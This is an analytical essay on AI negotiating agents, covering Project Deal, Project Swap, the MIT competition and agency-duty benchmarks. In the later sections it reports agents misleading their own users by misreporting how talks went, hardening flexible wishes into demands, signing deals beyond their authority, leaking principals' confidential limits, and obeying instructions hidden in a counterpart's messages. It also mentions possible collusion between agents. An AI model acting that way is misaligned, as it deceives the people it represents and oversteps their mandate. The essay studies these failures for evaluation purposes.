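In practice, it is also harder to tell why an agent made a concession. The car sellers knew roughly what mattered to their side, so their generous concessions were mostly bargaining errors. An agent that had interviewed a real seller might make the same concession because it thought she didn't mind. Li and colleagues' results also can't show whether agents read other people's interests into their own principals, as they do into their counterparts. Their agents worked from complete tables, whereas an agent representing a tenant who gives short answers might fill the gaps with what tenants usually want.

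### Why book traders could do better

Anthropic concluded that the agents in Project Swap traded well, and that missing information about people caused most of the shortfall. This contrasts with the losses described above, largely because the tasks differ. Two agents with one book each can make only one exchange, and each only has to judge whether its principal would prefer the other book. They don't have to search thousands of packages or decide which issue to concede, which is where the agents tested by Li and colleagues and by Cosentino and colleagues lost value. There is also no price that an opening offer could influence. An agent that fails to agree with one partner can try many others, while a tenant's agent that fails to agree with the landlord loses the flat. The hard part of a book market is finding suitable partners and arranging longer chains of swaps, and none of the four studies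 tested this.

The choice of model may also have helped. Project Swap used only Claude, and the two Claude models in TERMS-Bench came first and third of 13 in surplus. The car negotiations used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. But even Claude Opus 4.6 won only 76% of what the reference bargainer won, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 won slightly less, so using a recent Claude model doesn't guarantee excellent bargaining.

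The benchmarks also differ, because another person's gain can offset one person's bad bargain in Project Swap's market-wide total. Bad trading can also lose less value when agents know little about their principals. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for agents that match their principals on 61% of pairs, perfect trading would achieve only 34% of the possible gain over a random handout. Li and colleagues' agents recovered about 15% of what a random acceptable package would have lost. If the book traders had used their information equally poorly, they would have achieved about 5% of the possible gain. The bargaining gap would then be 29 percentage points and the understanding gap 66, so missing information would still be the larger cause.

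The four studies are therefore consistent with Anthropic's view of what caused most of the shortfall, at least when the evaluator replaces the negotiator first. But they give reason to doubt that the same agents would trade well in a negotiation with a price, several issues and a single counterpart, such as a lease negotiation.

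## Ruthless or prosocial: what instructions change

A principal can tell an agent how to bargain as well as what to bargain for. The tenant might add "be ruthless" to her instructions, or "make sure the landlord is happy too". Either instruction could change how well the agent bargains, and the second could also change what it is trying to achieve. Anthropic tested both kinds of instruction by re-running every trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions. It found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

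### Ruthless and cooperative book traders

Clubic reports that half the agents had to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. On a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents did 0.02 points better than cooperative ones. Agents running on Opus did 0.12 points better than those on the smaller Haiku. The score runs from 0 to 1, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Realtid.

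If the score rises in equal steps from the bottom of the ranking to the top, one place in a ranking of ten books is worth 0.11. The stronger model would then get its principal a book about one place higher, and ruthlessness would gain her about a fifth of a place. In a ranking of 33 books, roughly the number in an average office, the stronger model would gain her about four places and ruthlessness about two-thirds of a place.

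Clubic gives no margin of error for either figure. Dozens of re-runs average out the luck of particular conversations, but they reuse the same 201 people and the same books, so they can't show whether ruthlessness would gain as little among people with other tastes. The cooperative agents still had to win a book for their own person, so the two instructions were not opposites. An instruction to put other people first might have lowered results by much more than 0.02.

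Such a score measures how well Claude bargained for what it believed people wanted, not how much they actually gained. The two would be the same if participants gave their agents ranked lists of books, as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports, but Anthropic's summary describes the participants' rankings as a way to check the agents.

The gains are therefore probably smaller by the participants' own standards. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, only about 34% of a gain in believed value is real to the participants, so a gain of 0.12 would be worth about 0.04, and a gain of 0.02 less than 0.01. Both shrink by the same factor, so the choice of model still matters about six times as much as the instruction. The comparison may understate the benefit of Opus, because a score that takes Claude's ranking as correct would not measure any improvement in how well the stronger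 model understands people.

Clubic reports that cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones, but the ratio doesn't show how common this was. If each such book lowered the score by 0.2 points, a rise from 10% to 20% would reduce the average score by 0.02 points. A rise from 1% to 2% would reduce it by only 0.002 points, so most of a 0.02-point loss would have to come from something else.

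Some of these sacrifices probably benefited the participants. Participants disagreed with their agents about 39% of pairs, so when an agent gave up one book for another that Claude ranked lower, the participant would quite often have preferred the second book. This is most likely when the two books are close together in the ranking, because Claude most often gets the order wrong for those pairs.

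The difference of 0.02 is also weak evidence of what happens when everyone gives the same instruction. Suppose participants on an all-cooperative floor would average 0.60. If ruthless agents gain only what cooperative agents give up, a mixed floor might give the ruthless half 0.61 and the cooperative half 0.59, and an all-ruthless floor would again average 0.60. But if cooperative agents make possible trades that benefit the whole floor, an all-ruthless floor might average only 0.55, even though ruthless agents do better whenever the two kinds meet. An organiser would then want everyone to use cooperative agents, even though each participant would want a ruthless one. To find out which case applies, an evaluator has to compare whole floors with different mixes of instructions and count how many people go home without a book they like.

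### Tough instructions and asking prices

Project Deal provides a comparison in dollars, which makes the effects easier to interpret. Anthropic ran this market four times with 69 employees in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. In two runs every agent used Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. The 186 deals reported earlier come from one of the all-Opus runs.

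In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

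Participants could also say how they wanted their agents to bargain. One asked Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Claude later read all the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the estimated effects of those requests and of the model. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from Anthropic's published estimates and p-values.

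| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells (percentage points) | +6.6 (0 to +14) | +5.2 (−8 to +18) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to +$2.70) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

None of the effects of aggressive instructions is statistically significant, and Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more. The ranges support a weaker conclusion. Instructions and model have estimated effects of almost the same size on the chance of a sale, and aggressive buyers could have saved as much as buyers represented by Opus without the experiment detecting it. Anthropic assigned models at random but let participants choose their own instructions, so the comparison of instructions is between different people with different belongings, which makes it less precise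 and less reliable than the comparison of models.

The figure for sellers also depends on how one treats asking prices. Items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Anthropic's estimate of $0.95 adjusts for this difference. The adjustment is right if aggressive sellers owned more valuable things. But if they asked more for similar things, the high asking price was part of their aggressive approach, and the adjustment removes a real benefit of it. The same problem affects comparisons between models, since Opus got a better price for the ruby partly by asking for more.

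Telling an agent to start at a high price, such as $60, may therefore have more effect than telling it to "negotiate hard", which leaves the agent to decide what to ask for. This would fit the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, in which the final price tracked the first one named.

The agents followed instructions about style. One participant wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while bargaining for a broken folding bike. That buyer paid $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. An instruction can therefore change how an agent talks while the price depends mainly on something else, such as the model the other side's agent runs on.

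Much of the benefit of a better model seems to be an advantage over people with a worse one, so an individual gains less when everyone has a strong model. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. This comparison is rough because the items may have differed between the two groups.

The people on the losing side mostly didn't notice. Their almost identical fairness ratings, reported earlier, might have arisen because they had nothing to compare a deal with, but Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The sample is too small to distinguish a slight preference from none, but a large, obvious disadvantage would have produced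 a more lopsided split.

### Why warm agents did well at MIT

In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, so lasting differences between agents came from the instructions the entrants had written. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Clubic reports that Vaccaro has analysed more than 180,000. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, defined as acting in a friendly, sympathetic or sociable way and showing an understanding of the other side's needs.

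Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones, whether they were negotiating only the price of a chair or several issues in a lease or job offer. They earned more points overall when there were several issues, but fewer points per deal. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal. Warm agents also got better ratings for the impression they left on their counterparts. Other agents gave these ratings, which correlated at 0.54 with ratings by people who negotiated with the agents.

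These results are correlations, and the analysis adjusts only for dominance, so entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The entrants also knew that the judges would count the other side's impressions and the speed of agreement as well as the value an agent won. That gave them reasons to be friendly that a tenant looking for a cheap flat might not have.

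Whether toughness pays depends on how many deals it destroys:

expected gain = chance of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

Suppose a friendly agent gets the tenant a lease 95% of the time and gains her €120 a month when it does, for an average of €114. A tough agent that gains her €150 when it gets a lease does better on average only if it succeeds more than 76% of the time. It would average €135 with a 90% success rate but only €105 with a 70% rate, in which case she should send the friendly agent.

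GPT-4o-mini may have made impasses unusually important. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was the only one of 13 models that often failed to close a possible deal. Instructions that keep such a model negotiating can prevent many impasses. A model that nearly always reaches agreement has less to gain from warmth, so the lower gain per deal matters more. Vaccaro and colleagues also told every agent that it could walk away. A newer model might give different results with the same instructions.

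Failing to reach a deal also hurt an agent less in Anthropic's two markets, where it could turn to another partner, than in the MIT competition, where each negotiation had a single counterpart. Ruthless instructions can therefore produce a small gain in a market and a loss across the competition, and both results can be right.

### Opponents and wording

Toughness works best against a counterpart that gives way. In the MIT competition, every agent negotiated with every other, so an agent that relied on the other side to concede also faced agents doing the same. The agents in Anthropic's markets all ran on Claude, and many were not told to be tough.

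Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models. Agents with hostile personas earned more in these games than agents without them. But their opponent was an ordinary GPT-4 with no persona, and a tactic that beats such an opponent may fail against an agent that uses it too. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

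The strength of the wording also matters. Entrants in the MIT competition wrote whole strategies and had several days to test them, whereas the category "aggressive" in Project Deal could be based on a single remark in an interview. Anthropic notes some tension between Project Deal and the used-car study by Imas and colleagues, in which wording mattered a lot and better models made little difference. Participants in that study also wrote complete instructions and could rehearse them.

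These experiments don't show whether the model or the instructions matter more in general, because each result depends on which models and instructions the researchers compared. Project Deal used Opus and Haiku, the top and bottom of Anthropic's range at the time, but its instructions differed only slightly. Two similar models with very different instructions could easily produce the opposite ranking. Anthropic's finding is more useful as a claim about short remarks on attitude, which seem to have little effect on a capable model.

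The studies disagree partly because they treat failed negotiations differently. MIT's overall scores include them. Project Deal reports the chance of a sale and the price separately, so it doesn't show how an aggressive seller did overall once unsold items are counted.

### When the user stays in the conversation

The agent received all these instructions before bargaining began. Users who stay involved can correct an agent, encourage it or reject its deal, and their involvement makes more difference than most of the short instructions above. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared negotiations with and without a user in seven games, including a bicycle sale, a service contract and the division of camping supplies. They tested eight models and ran 100 negotiations for each combination of game, model and setting.

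In one setting, the agent had no user and received its principal's private information, such as her preferences or limits, in its prompt. In the other, a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. This simulated user had the same private information, shared it with the agent in a private conversation before and during the negotiation, and had to approve the final deal. It could not see what the two agents wrote to each other. Only one side had a user, and both agents ran on the same model.

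Agents with a user bargained harder and earned 13.7% more on average. Their opening offers were more demanding by 0.30 standard deviations, and their concessions were 0.37 standard deviations smaller. They also bargained for longer, with 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. However, their opening offers were less demanding in Deal or No Deal, a game about dividing books, hats and balls, and their concessions were larger in the camping game. These were also the two games where having a user made no significant difference to earnings. Both require players to trade items they value differently, and being firm is not enough to work out which trades would help.

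Given the two gaps, it is surprising that the agent that had to ask a user for their preferences got more than the agent that had the correct preferences in its prompt. A better preference model can't explain this, since the agent without a user already had complete information. The conversation must have changed how the agent bargained or made the user seem more demanding.

The content of the user's messages mattered more than the user's presence. When the user answered every message with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user took part in the opening conversation and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half the full effect. So the study is partly further evidence about instructions, and it suggests that they can matter a good deal when the agent receives them in a conversation about the task. The effect varied by model, from 19.0% for Claude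 Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Agents with a user also presented a flexible wish as a firm demand in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% without a user. Pan and colleagues call this preference hardening. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

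Longer negotiations give an agent more opportunities to do this, but they can explain only a small part of the increase. If each offer carried the same risk, going from 2.9 offers to 5.0 would raise the rate from 2.92% to about 5%. The rate may also rise because users talk about hopes and targets, which are more flexible than a list of values and limits and so easier to exaggerate.

An evaluator can't tell from the message alone whether the agent was bluffing or had misunderstood. Suppose a tenant says she would like to move in June but would accept July for a low enough rent, and her agent tells the landlord that July is impossible. The evaluator can test the agent by offering it a cheap July lease. If it accepts, it was using a bargaining tactic. If it refuses, it may have turned her wish into a limit in its own preference model, and any lease she loses as a result counts toward the understanding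 gap. In the experiments, hardening was only weakly related to earnings (a correlation of 0.08), so there is little sign that users benefited from it.

Adding a user also led to other bad behaviour. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, the agent misled or pressured its own user at least once, most often by misreporting what happened in the talks. One agent urged its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. The share of agents that misled or wrongly pressured the other side, or introduced terms that were not up for negotiation, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Another language model identified these cases, so the exact rates depend on its judgment.

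Even a passive user produced 8.6% of the first kind, without increasing earnings. Models differed widely. Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Since a language model also played the user, the study can't show how often real people would notice, or whether they would give their agents similar guidance.

### Kindness as a mistake or a goal

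When a cooperative book trader accepts a lower-ranked book so that someone else doesn't go without, the score treats this as a loss. Whether it is one depends on what the principal cares about. A simple way to represent this is to add a weight for other people:

principal's utility = her own gain + w × the other person's gain

The weight w is 0 for someone who cares only about her own book and 1 for someone who cares equally about both people. Suppose Dana values a thriller at 8 and a memoir at 6. If her agent takes the thriller, another participant, Eli, gets nothing. If it takes the memoir, Eli gets a book he values at 5.

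| Dana's weight on Eli's gain | Value to Dana of taking the thriller | Value to Dana of taking the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 9 |

A ruthless agent takes the thriller, while a cooperative agent takes the memoir. If Dana's weight is 0, the cooperative agent leaves her 2 points worse off. If it is 0.6, the ruthless agent leaves her 1 point worse off. A score based only on her ranking of the books would put the ruthless agent 2 points ahead in both cases, because she ranked the books as things for herself to read. The 0.02 points in Project Swap therefore measure how much worse participants' books were under cooperation, by Claude's estimate of their tastes. A participant who would gladly accept that difference for the sake of cooperating is no worse off overall.

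The two-gap formula can also classify the same loss as either an understanding gap or a bargaining gap, depending on what the agent believes. Suppose Dana's weight is 0, and her agent takes the instruction to look after everyone as evidence that she cares about Eli. Its preference model is wrong, and even the best negotiator working from that model would take the memoir, so the 2 points are an understanding gap. If the agent instead knows that she wants only the best book for herself but obeys the instruction anyway, its preference model is correct and the 2 points count as a bargaining gap. In both cases, the agent lost the points because it followed an instruction that did not match what Dana wanted, not because it bargained incompetently.

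Principals can have such wishes of their own. In Project Deal, the employee who wanted to seem nice to colleagues also told Claude that he wanted "to facilitate trade" and to help others with their hobbies. If his agent sold something for $3 less than it could have, the result would look worse in the sales figures, but by his own account the agent would have served him well. An agent that haggled with a colleague to get him the last $3 would have the understanding gap.

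Other principals want a considerate agent only because it brings them better results. The evidence from MIT gives a selfish tenant a reason to choose a friendly agent if a tough one might lose her the flat, but she still gives the landlord's gain a weight of 0. To tell the two motives apart, an evaluator could ask whether she would make a concession even if the landlord were certain to sign without it. If she would, the benchmark outcome should include his gain, and if not, a concession he didn't need is a bargaining error.

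Even a principal who cares about others may get the wrong result from a simple instruction. "Make sure everyone leaves with a book" sets a target that doesn't depend on how much anyone enjoys their book. Suppose Dana gives Eli's enjoyment a weight of 0.6, but the book left for him is worth only 0.5 to him. Taking the memoir is then worth 6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 6.3 to her, compared with 8 for the thriller. An agent that follows the instruction literally would still take the memoir, leaving Dana 1.7 points worse off.

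## What this means for people who delegate

A tenant who wants a better lease can spend longer briefing her agent or pay for a stronger model. A longer briefing reduces the understanding gap, while a stronger model mainly reduces the bargaining gap, so she needs to know roughly which is larger. She can check quickly by making up five leases and comparing her ranking of them with the agent's. If she prefers June without parking to July with it and the agent ranks them the other way, a better negotiator would only pursue the wrong lease more effectively. If the rankings match and the deals are still poor, a longer briefing won't help much, and she should change the model or the way she tells it to bargain.

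She may need both remedies. An agent that drops the June date as soon as the landlord refuses would waste even a perfect briefing.

### When one more question is worth the time

A question is useful only if the answer could change the deal:

value of a question = chance that the answer changes the deal × gain to the principal if it does − cost of asking

Suppose the agent is about to sign a lease that starts in July and includes parking, at a rent of €1,400. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the tenant values parking at €120 a month and a June start at €20, and a 20% chance that it is the other way round. The landlord would also accept a June start without parking at the same rent. If the tenant prefers June, switching gains her €100 a month, or €1,200 over a one-year lease. Asking her is therefore worth 20% of €1,200, or €240. If she values her time at €30 an hour, a one-minute answer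 costs her 50 cents.

Her answer may be unreliable. If it reflects her real priorities 90% of the time, the agent switches correctly in 18% of cases and mistakenly in 8%, so the question is worth €120. If the agent had been 95% sure, an answer that contradicted it would be wrong more often than right (9.5% of cases against 4.5%). One such answer would not justify changing the deal, so the agent should ask only if it is ready to follow up.

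Delaying to ask the tenant a question takes up her time and can also lose her the flat. Signing at once is worth €1,200 a year to her on average, and asking first raises this to €1,320. If waiting for her reply brings a 5% risk that the landlord lets the flat to someone else, asking is still better by €54. With a 10% risk, it is worse by €12. Asking during the interview carries no such risk, so the agent should ask about foreseeable trade-offs then and return to her later only about what it learns in the talks.

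With a paperback, far fewer questions are worth asking. If a better choice of book is worth €3 and a question has a 25% chance of leading to it, the question is worth 75 cents and costs 50. A second question with a 10% chance is worth only 30 cents, so it is not worth asking. At €30 an hour, the five-minute chats in Project Swap cost each person €2.50 in time.

Users also sometimes tune out frequent requests for approval, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges. In Plan Mode, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, the user instead reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, and can still intervene later. A plan for the lease might let the tenant check her priorities and limits in one sentence: "I will give up parking to get June, pay up to €1,520 for that, and refuse July above €1,400."

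The user should also see the final terms before the agent signs, in the counterpart's own words if possible. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents misled or pressured their own users in about one negotiation in seven, so an agent's summary is a weak basis for approval.

### Training a small model to bargain

If bargaining is the problem, training can help a great deal. Hua and colleagues used a method called SocialRL to train Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. The model played whole negotiations and received one score at the end, from 0 to 1, based on how good the deal was for its principal. Two of the six games were about dividing items, two were about prices, one was about a job contract, and one was the scheduling task described earlier.

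| | Average of six games | Marketplace purchases | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.389 | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Six specialists, each tested on its own game | 0.619 | 0.838 | 0.540 |
| One model trained on all six games | 0.627 | 0.803 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.613 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.702 |

Much of the change is easy to recognise in the buyers' opening offers. Buyers opened below their target price, which leaves room to concede, in only 3% of cases before training and 78% after. In the two price games, the researchers first had the model imitate examples of good bargaining, because it so rarely made a low opening offer by itself that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward.

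Training on one kind of negotiation could raise or lower the score on another. Training on second-hand sales raised the score for marketplace purchases from 0.174 to 0.491 without any practice on purchases. Training on scheduling lowered the score for second-hand sales from 0.318 to 0.167. The order of the six games also mattered, since a deliberately bad order produced an average of only 0.562. A company buying a "trained negotiator" should therefore test it on negotiations like its own.

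SocialRL addresses only the bargaining gap, because each agent received its principal's preferences. The reward depended only on the final deal, so training gave the agent no separate reason to keep secrets or respect limits on its authority.

### Training an agent to keep secrets

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect facts that the other side could exploit, such as a tenant's budget. A second language model, which did not have these facts, guessed them from each reply. A judge model measured the leakage by comparing these guesses with the truth, giving more weight to more damaging facts. The reward was the reply's usefulness minus half the leakage, each scored from 0 to 1.

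| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

Usefulness rose as leakage fell, so the models did not simply become silent. They don't seem to have started lying instead. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

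Users who can't train a model can choose one that leaks less. Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19%. Prompting was less dependable. A prompt about loyalty cut Llama's leakage from 37% to 19% but made no difference to Marin's and slightly raised Opus's.

The leaks that remained after training mostly came from over-explaining. An agent might support a reasonable request for a June move-in by adding that the tenant's current lease ends on 31 May, from which the landlord can infer that the tenant is in a hurry.

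The same training covered manipulation. Agents had to choose among options after someone had added material such as fabricated endorsements to the evidence. Marin's share of correct decisions rose from 52% to 80%. This improvement and the reduction in leakage could both narrow the bargaining gap, but neither addresses the understanding gap, because the agents received the relevant facts about their users. Huang and colleagues scored single replies, so their results don't show how much better the final deals would be.

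The researchers sorted the facts in advance into those the agent needed to share and those it should protect. In a real lease negotiation, the agent has to sort them itself. It can't trade parking for the June date without showing some interest in June, but it never has to mention that the tenant would pay €1,520.

### How a good deal can breach the mandate

An agent can leave its principal better off and still do something she did not authorise. Liu (2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench in *Faithful Delegates?* to measure this. Its 1,764 scenarios include refunds, hospital bills and private sales. Simple programs play both the principal and the counterpart. The principal sets one figure that the agent may accept on its own and a less favourable one that it must never go beyond. The agent must ask the principal about anything between the two.

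Liu took five duties from the American law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and checked them automatically in the record of each negotiation. The last column gives the range across 17 models.

| Duty | What counts as a failure | How often models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepting terms worse than the principal's current limit | 1–26% |
| Authority | Accepting terms in the "ask me first" range, or sharing a protected document, without approval | 2–23% |
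| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a passport number | 3–33% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount the other side has not offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Not taking the case to a higher level when a company refuses to move | 25–93% of such cases |

To detect leaks, the program searches the agent's messages for distinctive strings such as account numbers. It counts a limit as revealed when the figure appears in the same sentence as words such as "the lowest we can accept". The candour check is narrower than the duty of candour, since a wrong amount might be part of a request to approve a counter-offer. Liu therefore reports the candour result as a warning sign and leaves it, along with diligence, out of the main score.

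That score, called faithful success, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models achieved it in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A fixed set of rules achieved it in 92%, although Liu wrote those rules knowing how the scenarios were built.

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% involved at least one breach. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still did better than her limit. So in about one agreement in seven, the agent improperly obtained a gain for the principal.

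Suppose the tenant lets her agent sign a June lease without parking at up to €1,400 a month and tells it to ask her about any rent between €1,400 and €1,520. It signs at €1,450 without asking. By the values she gave it, she is €70 a month better off than with her fallback, so a measure of surplus would count the lease as a success. But she may have kept the decision for herself because her situation could change, for instance if a friend offered her a cheaper flat that morning. An agent can't detect such a change by checking its own preference model, which is why the duty to ask is most useful when the agent is confident and wrong. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightened the limit during the talks, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards satisfied only the old limit.

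A breach of confidentiality can also do harm that doesn't appear in the terms of the deal. If the agent sends the landlord the tenant's passport number, the tenant may suffer for it later, even if the rent may be excellent. The two-gap formula leaves out this harm unless the evaluator includes it in the tenant's utility.

Revealing a limit reduces the agent's share more directly in this benchmark, because the counterpart program offers exactly the revealed amount and never improves on it. When Liu added one revealing sentence to the rule-based agent's messages, the agent's share of the achievable surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. With two language models, the loss was about 0.3 in negotiations that still ended in a deal. Language models playing the counterpart often fail to exploit such information, so these losses are close to a worst case.

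An instruction hidden in the counterpart's message raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, more than any other kind of pressure. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. All 17 models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them. They ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the leading commercial models might do better.

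Liu tried three remedies on one of the models. A checklist of duties in the prompt had no significant effect. A more elaborate prompt reduced breaches but cut agreements from 59% to 26%. A program that blocked unauthorised steps eliminated nearly all unapproved agreements, but it didn't check messages, so it didn't prevent leaks. Principals would be wise to use software to enforce limits on signing, since asking for approval in this benchmark takes only one turn of the conversation. Preventing leaks requires a better model or a filter on what the agent writes.

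### Adviser or delegate

All these agents acted on their own, which many people don't want. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each of three games. An adviser proposed moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made moves that the player couldn't veto. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three roles, and players could decline its help on any turn.

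Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for future games, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI at all. But access to the delegate was associated with the largest gain in the share of possible surplus captured, at 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Groups without AI had captured 54% of the possible surplus in an earlier study.

Players with an adviser used it for only 55% of their offers. They sent most of its proposals unchanged, but when they edited one, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Accepted trades that began as the adviser's proposals created about 20% more joint value than those players proposed by themselves, so players lost value by ignoring it.

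People who never let the delegate make an offer also did well. Their surplus was 21.6% higher than that of players in the games without AI, perhaps because they received better offers from other players' delegates.

Both gains are uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value is 0.10 for the delegate's effect on groups and 0.16 for the gain for non-users. Zhu and colleagues point out that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play without the delegate's help. The games without AI also involved different participants. Players had 60 seconds per offer, and the model used about ten of them, so players with an adviser had little time to judge its advice.

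The experiment also leaves out the best reason for keeping control. The researchers assigned each player a value for every chip, and the delegate knew these values, so a human check could not correct a misunderstanding. With a real tenant, it could. Suppose her review catches 80% of misread priorities, each of which would cost her €100 a month, but her caution weakens the agent's bargaining by €15 a month. Control then pays if the agent misreads her more than about 19% of the time:

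0.8 × chance of misreading × €100 > €15

A person who has tested the agent's ranking of possible leases can therefore give it more freedom. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts by itself unless the user vetoes the move within a set time. This protects the agent's offers from small, cautious edits and still gives the user a chance to stop a serious mistake. But the veto only helps if the user checks the agent's moves, and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues found that people check recommendations less carefully after answering an assistant's questions.

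### Losses that users cannot see

Complaints are unlikely to expose bad agents. In Project Deal, participants with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Misunderstandings are just as hard to notice. For example, a tenant who moves in July may never learn that June was available. So star ratings would reward agents for being pleasant and closing deals.

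Access to good agents is also uneven. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots, for subscribers to two of the more expensive ChatGPT plans, and that Meta charges people who exceed the free allowance for its Muse agent. Michelle Vaccaro, whose negotiation competition is described earlier, told the *Financial Times* that such agents could help people who could never afford a professional negotiator, but could widen inequalities if wealthy people get the best ones first.

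When the parties are only dividing a fixed surplus, a better agent for one side gains money at the other's expense. Suppose an upgrade costs €10 a month and moves the monthly rent by €20 in favour of whoever has it. If only the landlord upgrades, he gains €10 a month after paying for the upgrade, and the tenant loses €20. If both upgrade, the rent stays the same and each is €10 worse off. Better agents can also create value by finding trades, such as parking for the June date, in which case both upgrades may be worthwhile.

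Landlords' agents may also be better at understanding what their clients want. A company that lets 500 flats can describe its priorities once, correct the description after each lease and spread that work over all its flats, while a tenant has to start again every few years.

People outside the negotiation also face a risk. Clubic reports that in July the French competition authority relayed companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. The authority also called for open standards, so that no dominant company can set the rules of these markets alone.

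### Writing rules for negotiating agents

For now, the companies that build the agents are writing most of the rules. The *Financial Times* reported on 18 October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*). Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes, according to NDTV Profit's account of the article. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how to judge other agents' reliability without growing ever more suspicious of them. The company declined to comment, Clubic reports.

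Another idea under consideration is a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules her agent must follow. This resembles a mandate in French law, which bars a representative from exceeding the powers the principal has granted. Such a document could settle whether the agent had authority to sign. It would not show that the agent understood the tenant, since she could sign a mandate that mistakenly lists parking as her priority. It would also have to prove the agent's authority without revealing the tenant's limit to the landlord.

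Anthropic's report on Project Swap goes further in addressing the understanding gap. According to Colliander, it compares AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with other professionals who must pass licensing exams. It suggests that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. The certification and the test correspond closely to the two gaps, and an agent could pass one and fail the other.

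Whether an agent should also protect the other side is harder to settle. One argument for representing only the tenant is that the landlord has his own agent, so if only hers makes allowances, she gets a worse deal. She would also find it harder to hold her agent to account, because it could explain any weak deal as an attempt to be fair. And to be fair, an agent has to identify what the other side wants. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents identified the counterpart's top priority only about half the time, so a concession intended to help the other side could easily be worth little to them.

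One argument for limits is that principals would benefit from them too. A tenant might gain if her agent hid instructions in its messages to the landlord's agent, but she would lose if his agent did the same, and both would have to pay for defences. Limits also matter because the landlord may be an elderly man with no agent, and because agents can misunderstand what their principals want. An agent that wrongly thinks the tenant needs parking may fight hard for a space worth €20 to her and €90 to the landlord, and fighting harder would destroy more value.

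These arguments support different kinds of rule. There is a strong case for rules such as bans on lying and hidden instructions, which require no knowledge of the other side's preferences. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent can guard its principal's secrets without lying more. They also put legal duties to disclose above loyalty, and their benchmark excludes situations where such duties apply.

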